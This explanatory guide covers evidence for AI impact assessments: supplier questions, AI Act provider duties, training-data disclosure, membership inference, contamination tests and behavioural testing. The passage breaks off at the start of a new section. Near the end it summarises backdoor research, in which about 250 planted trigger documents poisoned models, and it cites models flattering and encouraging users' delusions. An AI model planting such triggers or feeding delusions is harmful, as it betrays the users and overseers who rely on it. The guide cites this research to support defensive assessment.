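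The product around a model can change while the model stays the same. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code, its coding agent, less wordy by adding an instruction that capped the text between actions at 25 words and most final answers at 100. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that this was one of three product changes behind weeks of complaints, and that none of them affected the API or the weights. Testing the model through the API that week would therefore not have revealed the problem.

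The servers that handle requests matter as well. In August 2025 a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on the cloud platform Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. An assessor who asked only for the average share of misrouted requests would have badly underestimated how many people the fault reached. The company's usual tests did not capture the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

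Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, doesn't always become the provider of the result. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that in such cases the rules don't settle who is responsible for the modified model's compliance, so nobody may update its documentation. An assessor could then receive a document that describes the original model instead of the one the office uses. If the weights were downloaded, the provider cannot see how they are used, repair a fault or withdraw the copy. Firms also often compress weights to run them on cheaper hardware, which can change the model's answers.

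### A recruitment tool and the hiring process around it

Knowing who controls each link doesn't show how decisions change when a system is added to an existing process. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes a case in which assessors modelled the tool, the process and the connection between them separately. A municipality was considering a vendor's AI tool for screening job applicants, and an auditing firm assessed it before deployment.

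In this method, assessors draw a diagram in which each arrow represents a step that turns some information into other information. They sketch the steps from documents and interviews, organize them into a network, and note who is responsible for each. They mark where a step could go systematically wrong and follow the arrows to see whom the error would reach. The same notation covers software and people, so a recruiter watching a video and a model producing a score are both drawn as steps.

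The evidence on the vendor's tool came from its documentation, a live demonstration and four interviews, two of them with municipal employees who had encountered the tool as job candidates elsewhere. A chat module asks the candidate questions and records the answers without evaluating them. A separate module translates each answer, scores it independently of the others, and ranks candidates by their weighted total. Because each score depends on a single translated answer, a candidate's grammar or background in one answer is unlikely to affect the other scores. The vendor's own tests found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most-used scoring models.

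But in some cases the vendor passed the scoring to outside human scorers, who read the whole interview and so had far more clues about who the candidate was. The reassuring test results did not cover these scorers. Recruiters could open every answer and its score, but they couldn't edit the score or see whether a model or a person had given it. The candidates whom the impact assessors interviewed hadn't understood that the friendly chat and the scoring were separate.

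To learn how the municipality recruited without the tool, the assessors held ten interviews and read internal guidelines. In high-volume recruitment, candidates recorded a video interview. Recruiters assessed it, then used the recorded scores and preferences to sort candidates among several vacancies. The hiring manager, who was formally responsible for the appointment, took part only at the beginning and the end.

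The assessors then combined the two diagrams in three ways:

- The tool filters candidates at the start, its score is thrown away, and the old process continues.
- The tool's scores sit beside the recruiters' own, with no rule for what to do when they disagree.
- The tool replaces the video interview and draws up the shortlist.

The vendor described the tool as support for recruiters, who would make the decisions. That description is hard to defend under the third arrangement, because recruiters would choose from the tool's list without having interviewed anyone and could not correct a score. They would also have less information for matching people to vacancies, because the tool had no equivalent of the sorting step. The combined view also showed that the vendor's risk assessment, which concentrated on the accuracy and fairness of its models, left the municipality largely responsible for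 managing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The municipality could not change the screen that encouraged this bias. A test of the tool alone could not have distinguished the three arrangements, just as a test of the rail operator's ranking could not show how far down the list screeners would read.

Brännström and colleagues consider the harm from the first arrangement limited because the score does not influence anything later in the process. This seems to understate the harm, since a candidate whom the filter wrongly removes is rejected, just like one who misses the shortlist.

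The case is evidence that the method helps assessors find questions worth asking, but the diagrams only show where bias could arise and don't measure how often it does. The study also did not compare the method with a simpler one. In interviews three months later, municipal staff reported new checkpoints and documentation routines, and described the process as demanding but useful. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment but not for the research.

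### Getting information from suppliers

The municipality's vendor opened its documents and answered questions, but many organisations don't have a vendor that does this. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) reports a study by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, of how companies carry out AI impact assessments. The researchers began in spring 2024 with companies' public documents on AI governance. In July they held a workshop with more than 20 member companies, followed by individual interviews and further meetings. They consulted over 60 companies in total, all anonymously.

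Many of these companies struggled to get the information they needed from outside model developers and system vendors. Some suppliers cited trade secrets. Others could not answer because their training data were too large to inspect or they couldn't explain how the model reached its outputs. Sometimes the contact was a salesperson or lawyer without the technical knowledge to answer, or the vendor had never received the information from the model's developer. Several participants said suppliers had become more open in recent years.

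The study gives no percentages, so "many" could mean a third or nearly all. The interviews are now two years old, and the participants were all private companies with an interest in privacy. A small public office with less bargaining power would probably find it harder to get answers, but the study has no data on that. Berrick also found that organisations may question well-known suppliers less closely. The Claude faults, which a well-known laboratory's own tests missed, suggest that organisations should question these suppliers at least as closely as others.

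A useful request is short enough for an engineer to answer in an afternoon, and it asks for facts about the product the office will actually use:

1. Which model and version does the product use, who hosts it, and can we stay on one version?
2. What standing instructions does the model receive, and may we read them?
3. Which filters check inputs and outputs, and what does a user see when one intervenes?
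4. What happens to a document before the model receives it, including cutting, conversion and translation?
5. Which other systems can it read or change, and with whose permissions?
6. Does a person ever do part of the work, and would our staff know?
7. Which tests did you run for accuracy and bias, on which configuration and date, with what results for our languages?
8. Which failures do you already know about?
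9. Which changes will you announce, and how long beforehand?
10. What do you log, who can read it, how long do you keep it, and can we export it?
11. What data go back to you or to your own suppliers?
12. Which of these questions could your suppliers not answer for you?

The practitioners in Berrick's study also raised questions about bias tests, accuracy measures and data sent back to the supplier. The study recommends asking fewer questions, finding a technical contact and, where appropriate, looking for another supplier.

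If the supplier refuses, the housing office can still test for facts that leave traces in the output. For example, it can discover the two-page limit without permission by using a few marked letters. No test today can detect next month's update, so the office needs a contract clause requiring notice of changes, access to logs and a right to test, and it has most leverage before it signs. One company in the study got answers by pointing to its legal obligations and the risk to the supplier's reputation.

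When the office can't test something or secure it by contract, it can restrict how the assistant is used. If nobody will say which benefit records the assistant reads, the office can switch off its access to them. If the supplier won't say how the assistant drafts letters, caseworkers can use the fixed paragraph for appeal deadlines. Restriction gives up some of the benefit, so it makes most sense where an error would do serious harm. For everything else, the assessors should record the gap in a form the decision-maker can use: "The supplier declined on 14 January to state the model version. We can't tell whether our test results will still hold in March."

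### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

A deployer that changes a system may become its provider in law. The text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, names three ways this can happen:

- Rebranding: the deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
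- Modifying: it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- Repurposing: it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines when a change is "substantial". The change must come after the system reaches the market or enters service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the original conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The intended purpose is whatever the provider specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so assessors should keep copies of all three.

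The housing office could become the provider of the ranking assistant by renaming it "CityHome". It could also become a provider by setting up a general office chatbot to rank applicants for public benefits, even without changing the code. It would then have to meet the provider's obligations, including the conformity assessment.

The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. Under the amended text, this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one does not have to help. An office that builds its ranking tool on a chatbot whose terms include that restriction would take on all the duties of a provider and have no right to the documents.

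A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A deployer is not a party to that agreement, but it can ask its supplier whether one exists and what it covers.

Many ordinary changes are hard to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks outside candidates for entry-level jobs. It then uses the tool for promotions, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds video analysis. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if they weren't foreseen in the conformity assessment. The classification is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications,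 or lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings.

Schnurr's paper argues that a low threshold could turn a great many deployers into providers. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where these lines are drawn, but the difficulty is real. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system clearly becomes a provider. It is unclear whether an employer does when its human resources staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates before ranking them by hand. An agent could also drift into a high-risk task that nobody assigned, and the repurposing rule does not handle that case well. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on these questions.

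Assessors can judge the evidence before a company's legal role is settled. A retailer that lowers the shortlist cut-off in a vendor's hiring tool may still be only a deployer, but the change affects which candidates the tool rejects, so the vendor's error rates at the old cut-off no longer apply.

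## Gathering evidence about training data and other data sources

If the housing office asks its supplier about "the training data", the supplier may describe only one of several datasets that affect the assistant's rankings. The laboratory first trained the language model on a vast amount of text, called the pretraining data. The laboratory, the software company or both then fine-tuned it on examples of the work they wanted it to do. Preference data record which of two answers a person or another model judged better, and developers use them to make a model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. The system receives other data only while it runs. It may look up documents, such as the city's housing rules, and it receives live inputs, which here are the applications and their letters.

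Assessors should list each kind separately, because different organisations hold them and different faults matter in each. Suppose that the software company fine-tuned the assistant on 20,000 past applications from another city, and that the assistant looks up the housing rules before it drafts a letter. The office could then ask:

| Data | Origin and permission | Groups and languages | Labels | Age | Personal data |
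|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Which websites, datasets and licences? Did the crawler respect opt-outs? | How much is in Somali, and is it real Somali? | Did anyone score or filter documents, and by what rule? | When did collection end? | What did the developer remove, and how? |
| Fine-tuning | Whose records, and did that city agree to this use? | Which kinds of household are missing? | Who set the priority label, and what does it measure? | Which years, under which housing rules? | Could the model repeat an applicant's details? |
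| Preference | Who compared the answers: staff, contractors or a model? | Which languages could they read? | What instructions did they follow, and how often did they disagree? | Do the instructions predate a change of policy? | Do the answers come from users' conversations? |
| Retrieved documents | Who may add or edit them? | Do the translations match the original? | Are the titles and dates right? | Which version of the rules does the system find? | Can staff retrieve files they couldn't otherwise open? |
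| Live inputs | By which route do they arrive, and what have applicants agreed to? | Who can't submit a usable application? | Do all applicants read the form's categories the same way? | How old are the letters on arrival? | What goes back to the supplier, and for how long? |

The office can answer most of the last two rows itself, so it makes sense to start there. For example, if the city has cut the appeal period from 28 days to 21 but left the old page up, the assistant may put the old deadline in its letters, whatever data the laboratory used for pretraining.

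The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *AI Impact Assessment* (2024) applies its data questions to systems the ministry buys as well as those it builds. One of these questions concerns output that is fed back into the system as new input. In the earlier estimate, caseworkers followed 70% of the assistant's wrong rankings. If the software company later retrains the assistant on the caseworkers' final decisions, the training data will include those mistakes as examples of correct rankings.

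### Inspecting the data and reading the documentation

The strongest evidence comes from looking at the data, either by searching all of it or by reading a random sample. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had people read samples from 205 collections of web text, each labelled with a language. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others less than half the sentences were of acceptable quality. The problems were worst in languages with little text online. A data sheet that listed such a language as "included" would have been accurate but would not have shown whether the text was usable.

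The housing office will not get to read the laboratory's pretraining data, but it might persuade the software company to show it 300 of the 20,000 applications under a confidentiality agreement. If none of the 300 has a Somali letter, the office can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the applications do, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. This only works if the sample is random, so the office should choose the record numbers itself.

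Assessors can search the training data of a few open models. Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, along with a tool that finds passages in it matching a model's answer word for word. An assessor can use the tool to check whether an odd claim about tenants' rights came from a law textbook or a forum post.

In dataset documentation, the people who built a dataset describe where the data came from, who labelled them and what they left out. Good documentation can reveal things a sample can't, such as why a whole year of applications is missing. But it can be wrong. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, with error rates above 50%. An office with access to a sample should therefore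 check a few of the documentation's claims against it.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

Most deployers will not get a sample or full documentation of the pretraining data, but they can read the summaries that two laws now require developers to publish.

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has three sections. The first covers the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers the data sources, which include public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic (model-generated) data. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The form applies to every stage of training, from pretraining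 to the final adjustments. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that providers may give the size of their data in broad ranges. Providers also have to say less about licensed data, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries to assess, one of which did not state that it was meant to satisfy the Act. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

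All six have since published some. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, an AI Accountability Lab website that continues this work, listed 80 summaries and 46 models whose required summaries the researchers could not find. Those models include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The list reflects the researchers' preliminary reading of the law, and the AI Office is still investigating compliance.

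AI Accountability Lab grades each public summary of training data from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. The small French company Pleias gets A+ for both on one of its two summaries, and A for transparency and A+ for usefulness on the other. OpenAI's graded summaries all get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Anthropic's get C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the particular websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they had used. As a result, nobody can look up whether a given page was in the data.

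These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, which is slightly different from what an impact assessor needs. Bria AI's summary for Bria 3.2 earned an A for usefulness partly because the model was trained only on licensed data, and the form requires little detail about such data. Bielik, a Polish model, got only a C+, but its makers used an optional field to add details that would be more informative to a Polish housing office than Bria's higher grade. They explained that the training data focus on Polish and EU legal and administrative text and include Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

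California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. As reprinted in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, it applies to generative AI that developers have made publicly available to Californians since January 2022, free or paid. They must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics, including:

- the sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data
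- the number and types of data points
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

The twelve topics do not include the languages or groups of people that the data cover, which the housing office most wants to know about. The collection dates are more useful because, if collection ended before the city rewrote its housing rules, the model can get information about the new rules only from later documents, such as those the assistant looks up.

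The first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic were general and gave no details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The California law may also not survive in its present form. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers still have to comply in the meantime.

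### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. Twenty indicators concern data, including whether a company names its five largest sources of each kind, gives the mix of languages and states whether any outsider has direct access to the data. The average score across all 100 indicators was about 40; IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

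The average had been 58 the year before. Part of the drop is probably because the researchers changed many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The newest edition, from 2025, predates most of the EU summaries, so some of its data scores may now be too low.

The spread of scores matters more to a buyer than the average. The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, so an office that cares about training data can make disclosure a criterion when it chooses a supplier. It should still ask its own questions, because a company could satisfy the indicator for licensed text by naming its five largest sources, even if the only Somali text came from the sixth.

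A supplier's bare assurance, such as "our data are diverse and representative", ranks lowest on the scale. It is a little stronger in a contract, because the supplier may then lose money if it is false. Documents that look like better evidence can also contain bare assurances. In a data summary for its Phi-4 model, Microsoft responded to a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues gave the document an F for usefulness. Assessors should grade each answer separately, whatever the document is called.

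### Testing for text in closed data

When a supplier won't show its training data, assessors can use membership inference, which means trying to work out from the model's outputs whether a particular text was in the training set. A model tends to give higher probabilities to the words of a passage it trained on, so the simplest test flags passages whose words get unusually high probabilities.

Models also assign high probabilities to plain, common phrasing, so testers need a comparison. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits the original method to Shokri and colleagues. The tester trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with the text in question and some without it, then checks which group's outputs are more like the target's.

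Membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, works poorly on large language models. Their training datasets are enormous, and each text is often used only once or a few times, so a single text leaves little trace. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) reports several tests on models with known training data, and most of the tests did barely better than guessing. Some of the apparent successes arose because the texts from the training set were older than the others, so a test could do well just by telling old text from new.

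In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues used a much stronger test that relies on many comparison models trained on similar data. In practical settings, the test still scored a text from the training set higher than one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A housing office also could not afford to train the comparison models.

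A weak test can easily mislead. Suppose the office thinks there is a 10% chance that the laboratory trained on a particular guide to the city's housing rules. Its test flags 20% of texts that were in the training data and 10% of texts that weren't. If the test flags the guide, the chance that it was in the data is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 18\%$$

The guide probably wasn't in the training data, even after a positive result. Combining the results for many texts from one source gives a stronger signal, so the method is more promising for a newspaper with 50,000 articles than for an office with one guide. Even knowing for certain whether the guide was in the data wouldn't show that the model can apply its rules.

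Questions from a published test, or benchmark, may also have leaked into the training data. If they did, a high score may reflect memorization rather than skill. Someone with access to the data can search for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark, but this search misses paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. Its scores rose to the level of GPT-4, then the leading model, and the usual search did not detect the leak.

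Assessors can also use tests that don't require access to the training data. Oren, Meister and colleagues proposed one in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), for benchmarks whose questions could come in any order. The tester measures how probable the model makes the questions in their published order, then repeats this for many random orders. If the published order is more probable than all of 999 random ones, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 1,000, and the model has almost certainly trained on the file. A negative result is much weaker evidence, since the model may have trained on the questions in another order or one at a time. The tester also needs the model's word probabilities, which many providers don't release.

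The other approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for school arithmetic in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models lost up to eight percentage points, but the strongest hardly changed. A drop could also mean that the new questions are harder.

Developers could answer much of this themselves, but Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with its tests. Until companies disclose this, an office should give more weight to results on questions that have never been online.

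### A label that measured the wrong thing

A system trained on complete, recent and lawfully obtained data can still learn the wrong thing, because a label is often a proxy for something that nobody recorded. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines a well-known example, a commercial risk score that a large US hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

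The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost understated the needs of Black patients, although it seems a reasonable substitute for need because sick people need more treatment. Black patients' care cost about $1,801 a year less on average than that of equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than their health warranted, even though it did not use race as an input.

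Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of the automatically selected group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The usual accuracy check would have missed this because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

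The housing assistant could have the same fault. Say the software company had no record of how urgent the 20,000 old applications were, and labelled an application "urgent" if it led to a home within 30 days. Large families often wait longer because few flats have four bedrooms. The assistant would learn to rank large families low, and would appear accurate when tested against the company's own labels.

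To check a label, assessors can ask who recorded it and why, and then list every step between what they want to measure and the record. Here, a household has to be in need, a suitable flat has to become vacant, and someone has to offer it to them. The second step depends on family size, which makes the label an unreliable measure of need. Assessors can also have two experienced caseworkers grade the urgency of the 300 sample applications without seeing the labels, and then look for groups in which the grades and labels differ.

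### Why data can't settle how a system behaves

Even full access to well-labelled data would leave the model's behaviour uncertain, partly because a tiny part of the data can strongly affect it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of several sizes on text that included planted documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

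The planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the other documents were of similar length, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have had about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the planted ones. A sample of that size gives excellent evidence about the mix of languages in the data, but almost none about sabotage. The experiment does not show whether so few documents could produce a subtler behaviour, such as ranking certain applicants low, or do so in today's largest models.

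Reading every line of a training dataset can fail to reveal a trait that a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not share the same origin, so it matters which model produced any synthetic data. The EU form has fields for this information, while California's law only requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data.

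Betley, Cocola and colleagues found another such effect in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned a model to use nineteenth-century bird names. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were living in that century, and named the telegraph as a recent invention. The researchers designed their datasets to produce strange results, so the experiments don't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. But they show that reading the data can't replace testing the model, including on tasks that the fine-tuning did not touch.

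Some questions depend on the data alone, such as whether the other city was allowed to hand over its applicants' records. For questions about behaviour, the office should write test cases for each suspected problem: Somali letters with the same facts as English ones, pairs of applications that differ only in family size, and refusal letters that need the new appeal deadline.

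## Testing how the system behaves

In a behavioural test, assessors give the system inputs they understand well and count how often it handles them badly. The housing office already suspects problems with Somali letters, large families and the new appeal deadline, and it can test for each. It can also use the tests to measure the misranking rate for its estimate of how many households are delayed.

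*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies that work on measuring AI. It covers tests that a computer marks and leaves out deliberate attacks, but most of its steps apply more widely. Evaluators should decide what they want to measure, match real conditions as far as is practical, run each item several times, check the marking against human judgement and report the uncertainty. NAAIMES also warns against adjusting a system until it passes its tests, which is easy to do in good faith. If the office rewords the assistant's instructions in this way, its test cases no longer show how the assistant handles new ones. The office should therefore adjust the instructions using one set of cases and report results from another set that nobody has looked at in the meantime.

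### Test the configuration people will use

Anthropic's figures for Claude showed that a model can behave differently through an API and in an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this from outside the companies in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same benchmark questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, five times each through the API and through the ordinary web page. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference in API accuracy between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

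The researchers then tried to reproduce the web page's behaviour through the API, using publicly circulated copies of its standing instructions and a range of settings. This changed some answers but did not reliably remove the difference. Part of the difference may come from the model version, since providers don't disclose exactly which one the web page uses. But a buyer who relies on a published API score faces the same uncertainty.

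There is no standard correction for the gap between results from the API and the chat page, because it can go either way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging the delusion, through the API as on the chat page. ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse on the chat page. These results rest on only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route. The team also tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed, so every test result should include its date.

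The housing office should therefore run its test cases through the caseworkers' own screen, on release 3.2, using letters scanned on the office scanner. If the supplier offers only an API for bulk testing, the office can run 50 of the cases both ways and check whether the results match. It should keep every input and output, along with the version and settings, because no one can recheck an average later without them.

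### A university chatbot and its students' questions

The office also needs test inputs, some of which it can write itself to isolate a suspected cause, such as pairs of applications that differ only in family size. It also needs a sample of what people will type, which is harder to get before launch. Many teams instead use synthetic queries, which are test questions written by a model or an evaluator. A model can produce thousands of them from a set of documents in an afternoon.

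In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared AI-generated questions with students' own for MiNIonek, a chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology's Faculty of Mathematics and Information Science. MiNIonek answers questions about timetables, scholarships, syllabi and administrative procedures. It searches the faculty's web pages and PDF documents, then writes an answer from what it finds. The team had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from these documents through its default interface, as a busy developer might.

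The chatbot had not launched, so there were no records of use. The team instead surveyed enrolled students, asking what questions about their studies they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, the team had 322 questions from 89 people.

The generated questions hardly resembled the students' questions. A typical generated question asked, in a full formal sentence, about the administrative requirements for registering for the following semester. Students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?" The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones, while questions about internships were over four times as common in the generated set. No generated questions fell in the academic calendar category, which made up 7.5% of the students' set.

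The team compared search designs using Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page is among the first five results. Two of the designs searched by meaning, using different databases, and a third added keyword matching.

| Search design | Hit@5, generated questions | Hit@5, students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB database, meaning only | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
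| Qdrant database, meaning only | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant database, meaning and keywords | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

The third design's extra keyword matching brought no benefit on students' questions, which can be as short as "Timetable?" and contain only one keyword. Students would also have waited eight times as long as with the fastest design. Testing only on the generated questions, which are long and full of keywords, would have made the third design look like the one to buy.

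Kucia and Gawlik call this a reversal of the ranking, which is a little too strong. The scores of 0.545 and 0.527 correspond to about 90 and 87 correct results out of 165, so the three designs are practically tied. The drop from the generated set to the students' set is much too large to be chance. When the team drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions each, the third design never scored below 0.824.

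Even the students' scores overstate how well the search works. A quarter of the questions that the team could score had the same answer page, the university's academic calendar. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would also have scored 0.545. That program has an unfair advantage because someone had to see the questions to choose the pages. Still, a team that reported only "55% success" would not know how little of it came from searching well.

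Hit@5 also requires a known right page, which 157 of the 322 questions from students (49%) did not have. Some depended on the student's own circumstances or on live information, and others were too vague to match to one document. The chatbot should respond to these by asking for more detail, declining, or passing the student to a person. The generated questions could not test whether it does, because each came from a document that contained its answer. Questions without a fixed page to check against were also common in popular categories such as class schedules, where only 47% had one.

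The survey has limits too. People may write more briefly on a form than to a chatbot that might help them. Each person wrote between three and four questions on average, so the 322 questions are not independent, but the team's statistical tests treat them as if they were. Two annotators who knew the faculty well matched questions to pages, but only one of them worked on each question, so the team could not measure how often they would have disagreed. The 89 volunteers, all from one faculty, may differ from the students who would use the chatbot most.

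Generated questions are still useful for some choices. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared generated and human questions on four document collections. Systems scored worse on the human questions, as in Warsaw, but four search settings ranked in much the same order on both kinds. The generated questions were unreliable for choosing between five language models. The search settings differed mainly in how much text the system retrieved, whereas the Warsaw designs differed in how they searched, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree. For two of the collections, an expert had also kept only the sensible questions from real users, so those human sets lacked the kind of question that made up half of the Warsaw survey.

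Kucia and Gawlik recommend using both a generated set of questions, to check that the system can find every document, and 50 to 100 real questions, to see how it performs with users. The housing office could ask 30 caseworkers for the last three questions they had about a file, in the words they would have typed. Ninety questions are too few to give a precise error rate, but enough to show if, for example, half of them have no answer in the file. Once the assistant is in use, the office can replay recorded conversations to test it under more realistic conditions.

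### Repeat the runs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same application can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four fairly small models on 876 harmful requests, each sent 20 times, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same kind of response every time. The model might refuse in one run and comply in another.

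Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but does not remove it. Between 5% and 12% of requests still changed category over five runs, partly because of small differences in computation and partly because the model grading the responses was inconsistent. For one of the models, Larsen found that a single run matched the overall result from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature tested. Larger models may be more consistent, but the experiment did not include any.

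An assessor should run each test case repeatedly at the temperature the real product uses. The rarer the failures the assessor wants to find, the more runs each case needs. If a letter goes wrong one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of showing the failure, and ten runs have a 65% chance of showing at least one ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$).

The office should keep the result of every run, because the pattern of failures matters as well as their number. Suppose 100 letters, run five times each, produce ten failures, a rate of 2%. If two letters failed every time, something about those letters causes the assistant to fail, and somebody can look for it. If ten different letters failed once each, any letter may be at risk, and a second reading by a caseworker may be the only remedy.

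### Define failure and check the scorer

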